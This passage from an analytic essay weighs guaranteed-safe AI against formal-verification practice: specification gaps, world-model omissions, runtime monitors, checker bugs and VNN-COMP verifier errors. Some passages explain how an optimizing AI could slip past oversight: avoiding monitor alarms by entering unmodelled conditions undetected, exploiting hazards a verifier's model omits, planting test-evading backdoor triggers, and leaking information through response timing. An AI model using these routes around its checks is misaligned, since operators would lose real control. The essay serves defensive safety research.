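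Dalrymple and colleagues describe another version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification is a list of forbidden sequences, so, like the rule against overload, it permits anything its writers didn't think of. A list of approved sequences would fail by forbidding those things instead, which is much better for a gatekeeper facing a capable optimizer.

The drawback is that the proof establishes only that a sequence is on the list, so any assurance that the sequence is harmless depends on the board's judgement. Researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for the board to approve it. That delay may be tolerable for DNA, but new combinations of weather, demand and faults arise on a grid all the time, and an AI restricted to plans that engineers had already approved would add little.

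Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and declined to co-author it, called the hope of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but urgent risks from advanced AI to argue that it is important. The DNA exchange partly supports his criticism. Omohundro's version looks feasible because it leaves the hard question to a committee, while Ammann's addresses part of that question but needs science that doesn't exist yet. Still, a machine that can't make unapproved DNA would be worth having, so it seems wrong to call that safety property trivial.

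### What an open specification leaves out

Ammann also argues that a formal specification is explicit, so many people can audit it. By contrast, it is unclear how the written principles in Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, translate into behaviour. Explicitness helps auditors catch a wrong number, such as a limit of 100 MW for a line that can carry only 95, but a missing requirement is harder to notice.

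Verified software offers some experience with this. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. June 2026 slides from Lean present it as a program that an AI had "proved" correct. According to one of its main theorems, if you compress any data below one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back:

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

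As a specification, this equation has a gap much like the blackout. A program that copies its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. lean-zip does compress, and its other proofs cover parts of the compression format, so its agents didn't exploit the gap. But the equation also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, which are the files an attacker would send.

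The April 2026 article *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for such files. A Claude agent received the program with its theorems and documentation removed, so that the code's verified status wouldn't discourage the search. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105 million inputs.

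They found two bugs. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file can be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, then crashed. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was close to the largest number the machine could represent, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program then wrote far more data than the reserved space could hold. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug.

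The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, an impressive result for software that handles hostile files. Both bugs lay outside what the agents had proved, one because nobody had specified the archive reader's behaviour and the other because the proofs assumed the runtime was correct. The article's author learned of these gaps from crashes, although the theorems had been public throughout.

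Human experts leave such gaps too. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a study of three verified distributed systems in which researchers used a small patch to turn off the removal of duplicate requests. The broken program still passed verification. The tool IronSpec later found ten specification bugs in six systems verified with the language Dafny, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass.

### Looking for counterexamples

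Finally, Ammann suggests having narrow AI systems search a specification for surprising consequences and show them to people. Researchers who work on verified programs have begun to build such tools. Lahiri calls the wider task of translating what a user wants into specifications a machine can check "intent formalization".

Lahiri describes a method that checks a specification using examples of correct behaviour. A good specification should accept each correct output and reject the same output after a small change to it. The method exposed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every common element to be in the result, so an empty list always passed.

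The same method would probably expose the blackout. If we start from the intended plan and lower the power on the line step by step, the plan still meets the specification at every step, even at zero power. Any operator who saw that would know the specification was missing something.

A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and prompts the user to say which output is right. In a study that Lahiri cites, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

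Other tools compare the specification with a written requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. The first model doesn't see the requirement because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in the specification, even if a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. On 3,234 test cases in four formal languages, this method scored between 88 and 93 per cent, averaging the success rates for accepting faithful specifications and for flagging faulty ones. A single model that saw the specification and the requirement together scored between 80 and 84 per cent.

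Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When the single model received the same hints about harmless rewordings, it caught 95.9 per cent of the faulty Lean statements, while the two-step method caught 88.4 per cent. That is a bad trade for a gatekeeper, because a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, while a missed fault may let a harmful plan through. With the strongest judge that Amster and colleagues tried, in a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the extra step brought no gain. Such a comparison also can't be better than the requirement it starts from. "No line may carry more than its limit" faithfully describes the rule against overload, so claimcheck should approve it, even though a blackout would satisfy the rule.

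These checks will matter more as AI writes more of the specifications. In one problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program has to form pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6. Apparently deliberate tricks seem rarer than such slips. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write Dafny programs along with their specifications, examined 115 failures and found 60 specifications that were too weak but only 4 that were trivial. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) offers a quick filter for the trivial ones, which rejects code unless its stated guarantees refer to something defined in the separate specification. The filter doesn't catch cases where that definition fails to capture the intended requirement.

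Ammann wants people to remain able to audit what these assistants produce, because a fully automated process would inherit the assistants' mistakes and possibly their misalignment. Human auditing of the AI's findings would work well for the blackout on the grid, because an AI can find it and every operator would reject it. But if an AI reports that the specification allows a water-pumping station to lose power while the hospital keeps it, the operators may disagree about whether that is a counterexample.

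## What changes when the proof depends on a model of the world?

Even if the specification permits nothing the operators would reject, a proof that the AI's plan meets it is only a proof about a model of the grid. Contests in pure mathematics don't involve a model of the world, so their record can't show how often such models fail. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have a good argument that no amount of clever search can defeat the proof if the model is right, but most of the dispute is about whether it is right.

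### A bound that holds for every output

Let D be the set of possible dynamics that the world model allows for. For each m in D, let Pₘ(harm | a) be the probability of harm if the real system follows m and the AI's output a takes effect. The verifier accepts a only if

Pₘ(harm | a) ≤ ε for every m in D.

If the true dynamics belong to D, the proof covers them, so the real probability of harm is also at most ε.

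The bound holds however the AI found the output a, because it covers every output the verifier can accept. Even if the AI searched a billion outputs for the most dangerous acceptable one, that output would do harm with probability at most ε. With a fallible contest checker, by contrast, enough attempts at a false statement will eventually succeed. Optimization can break the guarantee only if one of its premises fails. The true dynamics may lie outside D, the specification may define harm too narrowly, or the verifier may accept a faulty certificate.

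*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a related result for a system that learns how likely different models of the world are. The system starts with a list of models, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It estimates an action's risk as the highest risk of harm predicted by any model whose probability is at least a threshold α. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model never falls below the threshold, and the estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action at every time. For a true model with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 1 per cent, α has to be below 1 in 100,000. The designers don't know which model is true, so they have to guess its prior. A lower guess requires a lower α, which keeps more wrong models under consideration and makes the system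 more cautious. If the true model isn't on the list, its prior is 0 and no positive α is small enough.

The model's probabilities must also account for what the AI knows. Suppose there are a hundred plans, each of which fails in a different one of a hundred equally likely weather patterns. The model gives every plan a risk of 1 per cent, which is correct on average. But an AI with a better weather forecast than the model's could choose the plan that will fail tomorrow. To prevent this, the model has to treat the weather as nondeterministic, listing the possible patterns without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to establish that a plan is safe in every pattern, so it would reject all hundred plans.

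### When the model omits a hazard

Suppose an AI can choose among 10,000 plans, all of which the verifier accepts. Ten of them cause harm through a hazard that the model omits, and those ten also score best on the task. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. The chance rises to about 10 per cent if the AI takes the best of 100 random plans, 63 per cent if it takes the best of 1,000, and 100 per cent if it takes the best of all 10,000. An engineer who tested 100 random plans would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

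There is a reason to expect dangerous plans to score best, though they won't always. In the earlier example of a town that needs 120 MW, the cheapest permitted plan that supplied everyone put exactly 100 MW on the line, which was the line's limit. But power lines overheat at lower loads in hot weather. If the real limit falls to 90 MW on the hottest days and the model keeps it at 100, the cheapest certified plan will overload the line on all of those days. Minimizing cost pushes the load to the highest level the model permits, so even a small error in that limit can do harm.

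Dalrymple and colleagues account for model error with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 100 steps, that probability is at least 90 per cent. But the error rate has to hold for the states the AI will bring about. Engineers who measure it during ordinary operation get something like the 0.1 per cent rate for a random choice, whereas the optimizer's rate in the same example was 100 per cent.

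### AI-written models that passed their test and lost

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) measured the effect of such omissions in games. Language models wrote the rules of a game as a program, and a conventional planner used the program to look ahead and choose moves. A program counted as "verified" if it correctly predicted the real game's result for every move in a set of randomly played games, which does not prove that the program is correct.

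The main game was a small relative of chess on a five-by-five board, with an added tiebreak. If both generals were still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces won. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 per cent of random games, because random players usually lose a general early, but it decided about half the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín gave the language model a description of the game without the tiebreak and had it write 20 programs. Nine passed the test. In the arena, planners with various models played against one that had the correct rules:

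| Model used by the planner | Games | Score (a draw counts as half a win) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | 2,400 | 49.5% |
| Hand-written, without the tiebreak | 2,400 | 40.4% |
| AI-written from incomplete rules, passed the test | 1,080 | 34.5% |
| AI-written from complete rules, passed the test | 2,400 | 47.1% |

Omitting only the tiebreak rule from the hand-written model lowered performance by about 9 percentage points. The AI-written programs did worse, probably because they had other small faults. Yet a model without the tiebreak rule was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions the planner visited.

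Whether an incomplete program passed depended on luck. In ten of the 20 cases the tiebreak never came up in the random games, and nine of those programs passed, while the other got the ordinary rules wrong. Whenever the tiebreak did come up, the program failed. If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, a test of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For this tiebreak that is 36 per cent with 40 games and 13 per cent with 80. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the harm the missing rule would cause to get the expected harm, which is highest for rules that come up rarely in random play but often in good play.

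A second game, Beacon, shows how severe this problem can be. Aguilar Martín designed it so that careless players lose early, and only about one random game in 65,000 reaches the final round, where each player has to guess a hidden fact about the other. A hand-made model that was wrong only in the final round passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a competently played one exposed the error. Beacon is artificial, but engineers working outside games should also test a world model on the plans an optimizer would choose, as well as on typical ones.

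More examples didn't teach the language models the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín ran the process 120 more times, with up to 200 games in the first sample, and every program still lacked the rule. In 12 further runs, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's own, but all 12 programs still lacked it. When the written instructions included the tiebreak, the model encoded it correctly at once. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses the hope that AI assistants will help experts write world models much faster. The experiment is a reason for caution, because its assistants formalized what they were told and did not detect what was missing. They came from the GPT-5.4 family, and stronger models may do better, but no model can learn a rule from a sample in which the rule never matters.

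The experiment did not involve proofs, but a sound verifier would not have prevented the losses, because it would have certified moves against rules that lacked the tiebreak. A complete check of the model would have caught the omission. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared an AI-written program with the real game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. This was possible because the true rules were available as another program, but nobody has such a program for a power grid.

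### Dickson's objection and the price of the reply

In a passage that Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson objects that formal guarantees concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, the engineers of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a complex physical system completely enough, and expects guarantees to hold for short periods at best.

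Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, engineers don't need complete data about the starting state if they know a range that contains it. They need a sound over-approximation, one that leaves out nothing the real system can do. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, if a model state covers the current real state, then every real state that can come next must be covered by a state the model allows next. By induction, the model then covers every possible course of events.

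On the grid, an over-approximation could allow for a range of line capacities instead of a single fixed value. The table shows the cheapest plan that delivers as much power as possible without any risk of overload. Prices are the same as before, and the local plant can supply at most 30 MW.

| Line capacity allowed for | Line | Local plant | Town receives | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW only | 100 MW | 20 MW | 120 MW | £8,000 |
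| 90 to 100 MW | 90 MW | 30 MW | 120 MW | £9,000 |
| 80 to 100 MW | 80 MW | 30 MW | 110 MW | £8,500 |
| 0 to 100 MW | 0 | 30 MW | 30 MW | £4,500 |

A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but it can only shorten the list of acceptable plans. Allowing for 90 MW costs the town £1,000 an hour, even in winter. If the model allows for 80 MW, the town goes short all year because of a few hot days. The last row is realistic too, since lines sometimes fail completely. But a gatekeeper that always allowed for this would cut off three quarters of the supply to prevent an overload. Engineers can recover some of the loss by learning more. With a thermometer on the line, they could use 100 MW on cool days and 90 MW on hot ones. This works because they understand how heat affects a power line. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for fields where the science is solid and chaotic effects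 don't dominate.

People are much harder to over-approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic and requiring safety for every behaviour in a set. That works for electricity demand, because the town's wiring limits how much power its residents can draw. But an AI that talks to its operators might manipulate them, and a commenter on Ammann's post asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Another commenter proposed assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits. This builds on Ammann's idea that an AI required to prove its solution is the only correct one can communicate at most one bit, by giving the solution or withholding it. People could then consult the AI no more than N times. The second commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that the AI could leak more information through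 how long it takes to answer. The proposal also leaves little use for an AI adviser on problems with many acceptable solutions.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is unrealistic to expect over-approximations to be both sound and useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. The unknowns are a more serious problem than the simplification Dickson points out, because an over-approximation can handle a quantity whose range engineers know, but engineers who had never thought about hot weather would have had no reason to give the line a range of capacities.

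Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI systems are dangerous mainly if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if they can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it. An AI with a more accurate model of the grid than the verifier's could then find a hazard that the verifier's model omits. They also concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either interpretability or accuracy. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that other people can challenge them.

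Steve Omohundro answers in a comment on Ammann's post that engineers can make the world simpler instead of modelling all of it. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that keep a circuit within conditions they understand. An operator could likewise bury or cool the line so that its capacity really was close to constant. This is a good answer for purpose-built equipment, but it helps less with an existing grid and not at all with the weather.

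### Monitors and backup controllers

Proponents supplement the model with a runtime monitor, which compares measurements from the working system with the model's predictions. If they disagree, a more cautious controller takes over. In the earlier frequency example, the model assumes that changes in demand shift the frequency by at most 0.05 hertz per step. If 70 per cent of a deviation remains one step later, a deviation of 0.1 hertz should become between 0.02 and 0.12 hertz. If the meter then shows a deviation of 0.15 hertz, demand must have added 0.08 hertz, so the model is wrong. The deviation is still within the permitted 0.2 hertz, which leaves time to act.

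A monitor can detect a hazard the model omits only if it measures something the hazard affects. On a hot day, a meter on the overloaded line would read 100 MW, just as the model predicted. A thermometer would reveal the problem, but engineers who had forgotten about the heat would be unlikely to install one.

Aircraft engineers already use the second part of this arrangement, the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, it hands control to a backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

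The original Simplex design requires a backup that engineers have proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and a second controller extends it into a sequence that should keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, the sequence might end with parking at the side of the road. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as the new backup plan. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with its stored plan.

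Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module replaces a safe plan only with another safe one. In a simulation, neural networks flying 15 aircraft across a circle caused a collision on their own, but kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart when the decision module was added.

Ammann cites this design to answer Dickson's point about short periods. The verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety; it doesn't have to prove that the AI will run the grid safely for years. This makes the proofs much easier, and the theorem is still as strong as the uniform bound, since neither controller has to be trustworthy.

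It also keeps the uniform bound's weakness. As Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge, a decision module that rejected every new plan would count as correct, so the safety theorem doesn't ensure that the AI gets to do anything useful. The checks also assume an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this excessive, because ordinary control theory assumes the same, but a hazard missing from the model can make both the AI's plan and the stored plan fail. If the stored plan for the grid also puts 100 MW on the line, switching to it on a hot day won't help.

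The backup should therefore depend on weaker assumptions than the AI's own plans do. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup its own world model, which assumes less about the car's surroundings, and a narrower specification that covers only the core safety requirements. On the grid, the backup could assume a line capacity of only 80 MW. The town would then go 10 MW short, which is unacceptable for a whole year but tolerable for an hour while engineers look for the fault. The extra caution reduces supply only while the backup is running. But a grid can't simply stop, as a car can at the side of the road, so even the backup needs a model good enough to keep balancing supply and demand.

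### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds considers runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but wrote under Ammann's post that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". If the guarantee were unconditional, he would be right. Ammann replies to critics that the approach doesn't promise 100 per cent safety. The proof establishes that the plan is safe if the model covers the world, and the monitor looks for evidence that it doesn't. In terms of risk,

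P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model is wrong and the backup doesn't prevent harm).

Suppose ε is one in a million and the engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model omits something important. Without a monitor, they can claim only that the risk is at most about 5 per cent. If the monitor and the backup would prevent harm in four out of five such cases, the figure falls to about 1 per cent. The monitor is far from pointless, but the one-in-a-million figure on the certificate barely affects the total. Hatfield-Dodds's remark is therefore wrong about monitoring but right about the word "guarantee", at least where the engineers are much less sure of the model than of the proof.

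The four-out-of-five figure is vulnerable to optimization. Engineers would probably estimate it from accidents and equipment faults, which don't depend on what the monitor measures, whereas an AI's plans might. If training penalizes the AI whenever the backup takes over, the AI will learn to avoid alarms. It can do that by staying away from conditions the model doesn't cover or by entering them in ways the instruments don't register.

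Some supporters of formal methods already describe proof more modestly. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls it one layer of defence among several and says that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite stance. On this view, a proof rules out attacks on the gap between a program and its specification, so the remaining attacks must use side channels or the gap between the specification and the world. This helps the people defending the system, who have fewer places to watch, but it also narrows the search for a capable optimizer.

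## Would a safety verifier be sounder than a contest's checker?

The bound on harm holds only if the verifier never accepts a faulty certificate. Lean's kernel repeatedly fell short of that standard in 2026, even though it only has to check mathematics. A safety verifier could do better if its designers keep it very small. But most physical systems require numerical methods that contests in pure mathematics don't need, and the tools that apply those methods to neural networks still give wrong answers.

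### Eleven levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Suppose an AI writes control software for the grid, and the software contains a fault that appears only under certain conditions. The last column, which doesn't come from their paper, uses this example to illustrate what each level would let through.

| Level | Method | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | Anything |
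| 1 | Improvised tests | Faults the testers didn't think of |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Faults outside the set, which the AI may know |
| 3 | Random tests built from a template | Faults that need an unusual combination of conditions |
| 4 | Fuzzing that adapts to the system's responses | Faults that give no outward hint before they appear |
| 5 | Fuzzing that also watches internal states | Faults the search doesn't reach in time |
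| 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | Faults not reached yet, with no estimate of how much is left |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | The same, though likely faults turn up sooner |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much is left | Faults in the part not yet covered |
| 9 | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure | Failures within the bound, and anything the world model omits |
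| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read | The same |

Suppose the software opens every circuit breaker when one meter sends a particular 32-bit value. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit values, so a million random tests have a 0.02 per cent chance of finding the fault. Deliberate faults can be even harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone can backdoor an AI model in a way that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

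They consider levels 8 to 10 strong, but level 8 is weaker than it looks against an optimizer. If tests have covered all but a millionth of the possible readings, the remaining risk is one in a million only if every reading is equally likely to be the one that triggers the fault. An AI that could predict which readings the tests would miss could choose one of those as the trigger. A level 9 proof covers every reading, so the AI would have no unchecked reading to choose.

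The scale grades the kind of evidence and does not account for bugs in the program that checks it. A proof that Lean accepts counts as level 9, and so would a proof of the same claim that exploited the Collatz bug.

### The case for a very small checker

Max Tegmark's answer to such bugs is that a proof is far easier to check than to find, an argument he and Steve Omohundro made in 2023. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he says a Metamath checker takes 350 lines of Python, which people can easily understand. Omohundro, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the gatekeeper's check "a simple and cheap operation".

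Metamath's checker can be so short because it essentially only does substitution. From the theorem x = x, for example, a proof may replace x with 2 + 3 to get 2 + 3 = 2 + 3. The checker makes the replacement and compares the symbols. Several of Lean's kernel bugs were in code for nested types or for deciding whether two expressions are equal, and a Metamath checker has no such code. Metamath proofs are longer, though, because the author must spell out steps that Lean's kernel would compute automatically. This is a nuisance for a mathematician but may not matter much when an AI writes the proof.

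Reading the program's 350 lines won't reveal every danger, because the program runs on a far longer Python interpreter that may have bugs of its own. One of Lean's bugs was a counter overflow in the software underneath its kernel.

Programmers can reduce this risk by proving the checker correct. They need to prove that for every statement S and proof p, if Check(S, p) = 1, then S follows from the axioms. Two of the kernels that now come with Lean are formally verified. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code, so its users don't have to trust a compiler.

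These proofs still assume that the formal description of the logic and the model of the processor are right. They also depend on another proof assistant to check them, although a bug there would do harm only if it happened to hide a bug in the new checker. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Any proof that a checker for such a logic never accepts `False` must therefore assume something that the logic can't prove.

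A correctness proof also protects only the code it covers. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug even though Carneiro wrote it with such proofs in mind, presumably because no finished proof covered the code for inductive types.

Despite these limits, there is a strong case that a safety verifier could be sounder than a contest's checker whenever the certificate is a complete logical proof. Contest organizers accept Lean because people and AI systems already write in it. The designers of a gatekeeper could require a much simpler format, forbid submitted code from running, and use a verified checker from the start.

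### What physical systems add

The proof that |xₖ| ≤ r for the grid's frequency would suit such a checker, because it needs only a few rules about exact numbers. For larger systems, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that never rises as the system runs. For xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ with |a| ≤ 1, the function V(x) = x² works, since V(xₖ₊₁) = a²·V(xₖ) ≤ V(xₖ). If V starts no higher than r², it never exceeds r², so the deviation stays within r.

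A proof that bounds a probability needs a similar function, called a supermartingale, which is never negative and whose expected value never rises. If this function is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.001, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 0.001.

For complicated systems, nobody can write such functions by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to search for them, while "the checker stays small and trusted".

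This last claim is doubtful for neural networks. Checking V(x) = x² takes one line of algebra, but if V is a network with thousands of weights and another network controls the grid, the verifier must show that V never rises from any of infinitely many states. The tools that can do this divide the states into regions, calculate bounds for each region and often use graphics processors for speed. These tools are large programs, and unless one also writes out a proof that a small program can check, the tool itself is the checker.

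Many verification tools also rely on a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The tool uses the solver to look for an input that makes the system fail, and reports that the system is safe if the solver finds that none exists. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug in cvc5, a leading solver. The solver reported that the equation 2x + y = 4, in arithmetic modulo a very large prime, had no solution, although x = 2 and y = 0 is one. It had treated x and y as bits, and if each is 0 or 1, the left side can't exceed 3. The code checked whether the variables were bits only after it had ruled out a solution. The fix, which reached the main version in February 2026, moved six lines of code.

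Some solvers can record a proof of their answer for a smaller program to check. In its thesis, ARIA lists two formats for such proofs among the certificates it wants to support. Using them would restore the division Tegmark describes between an untrusted search and a trusted check.

### ARIA's planned infrastructure

ARIA also wants a new modelling language. A real grid mixes continuous physics, random weather, on-off switches and perhaps neural controllers, which engineers now describe in different languages. The programme is looking for a common foundation that can express all of them, including unknowns that have no probabilities. Every definition in such a language becomes part of the trusted base, because even a perfect checker would not detect a wrong definition of "the probability of overload".

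The proofs would go into a database built for AI agents. An agent could make an entry conditional on a proof, so that every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Agents would work in parallel on their own copies and then merge their results. To keep up with them, the checker would run close to the model that writes the proofs and recheck only what a new entry affects.

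These features make sense for research, but a database that doesn't recheck everything has to rely on stored results. Lean's kernel relied on stored results of equality checks until an exploit took advantage of them. In a shared database, one false theorem can also become a premise in many other agents' proofs. A gatekeeper could avoid both dangers by rechecking the whole certificate with a slow, simple checker before anything reaches the grid. But if the certificate depends on a neural network, there may be no simple checker.

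### Wrong verdicts at VNN-COMP

The closest test of such verifiers is VNN-COMP, the neural-network competition that deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Some tasks resemble parts of a gatekeeper. In one group, a network predicts how to run a power system, and the tool must determine whether the prediction could overload a transmission line or break another physical limit by more than a set tolerance. The best tool solved 68 of these 69 tasks.

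Another group of tasks concerns Lyapunov functions for a neural controller that flies a small quadrotor. Two tools solved all 80 tasks, and the next best solved 9. But even these proofs are about a simplified model, because the designers replaced the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate it, which made the tasks easier for the tools.

The table shows the main results. "Marked wrong" includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample.

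| Tool | Tasks solved | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Of the other five tools, SobolBox had two answers marked wrong, CORA had one, and three had none.

These counts overstate the danger in one respect, since they combine false claims of safety with false reports of violations, which would only make a gatekeeper reject a good plan. Agate's developer, for example, blames its errors on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The scoring can also be at fault. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that two tools lost points for correct answers because their output format differed slightly from what the script expected.

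Other errors come from the method itself. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 wrong answers from seven tools, 55 of them from SobolBox. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the worst case near the most promising samples, and declares the network safe if the results stay within the limits. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the method is closer to fuzzing than to proof.

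α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, had only one error among more than 3,000 answers. That is impressive for a research tool but far too many for a certificate that promises a risk of one in a million. Also, the count includes only the errors that somebody caught.

Act's result on 200 image-recognition tasks suggests how many wrong answers a contest could fail to detect. Act declared the networks safe in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN could do so in only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so Act got full marks. Act may have a better method for this type of network, but it was far behind α,β-CROWN on most other tasks, so a bug may instead have made it answer "safe" every time. Its score would be the same either way. The task designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound tools.

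*SoundnessBench* (2024) offers a way to catch such errors. It contains networks trained to get certain chosen inputs wrong but to answer correctly and robustly almost everywhere else. Quick searches rarely find these planted counterexamples, so a tool has to rely on its verification method. The original benchmark has 26 networks with 206 counterexamples.

VNN-COMP 2026 used a version of the benchmark with 60 tasks. NeuralSAT had eight answers marked wrong and α,β-CROWN had one, although α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and proved the properties of 14 networks, with no recorded errors. A planted counterexample currently counts against a tool only if another tool finds it, but the organizers plan to explore using the known answers as the ground truth.

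AI wrote Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for people who expect AI to build safety verifiers, but they also need a way to trust an AI-written verifier without relying on the AI. A proof with each "safe" verdict would provide one. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

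### Rounding errors

Even a verifier with no bugs can be wrong about a deployed network, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, and different computers may add them in different orders.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can use such errors systematically. They searched for inputs that disproved one verifier's claims about an existing network. They also constructed networks whose design and weights made another verifier give wrong results. The constructed networks are the greater worry for a gatekeeper, because an AI that proposes a neural controller chooses the weights itself. *No Soundness in the Real World*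 (2025) argues that the problem persists because verifiers considered sound are sound only for an ideal network that calculates with full precision, while deployed networks calculate with limited precision.

In 2025, VNN-COMP's organizers found that the same counterexamples produced different outputs on different hardware. They scored the results twice, first requiring counterexamples to violate the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of SobolBox's "safe" answers that counted as correct fell from 1,122 to 740, while α,β-CROWN's stayed at 1,493.

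In 2026 the organizers changed the rules. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organizers calculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the requirement only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against a tool that answered "safe". Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both get full marks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes results reproducible but doesn't settle what another implementation would do. This is a reasonable way to run a contest, but grid operators need to know what their own controller will do.

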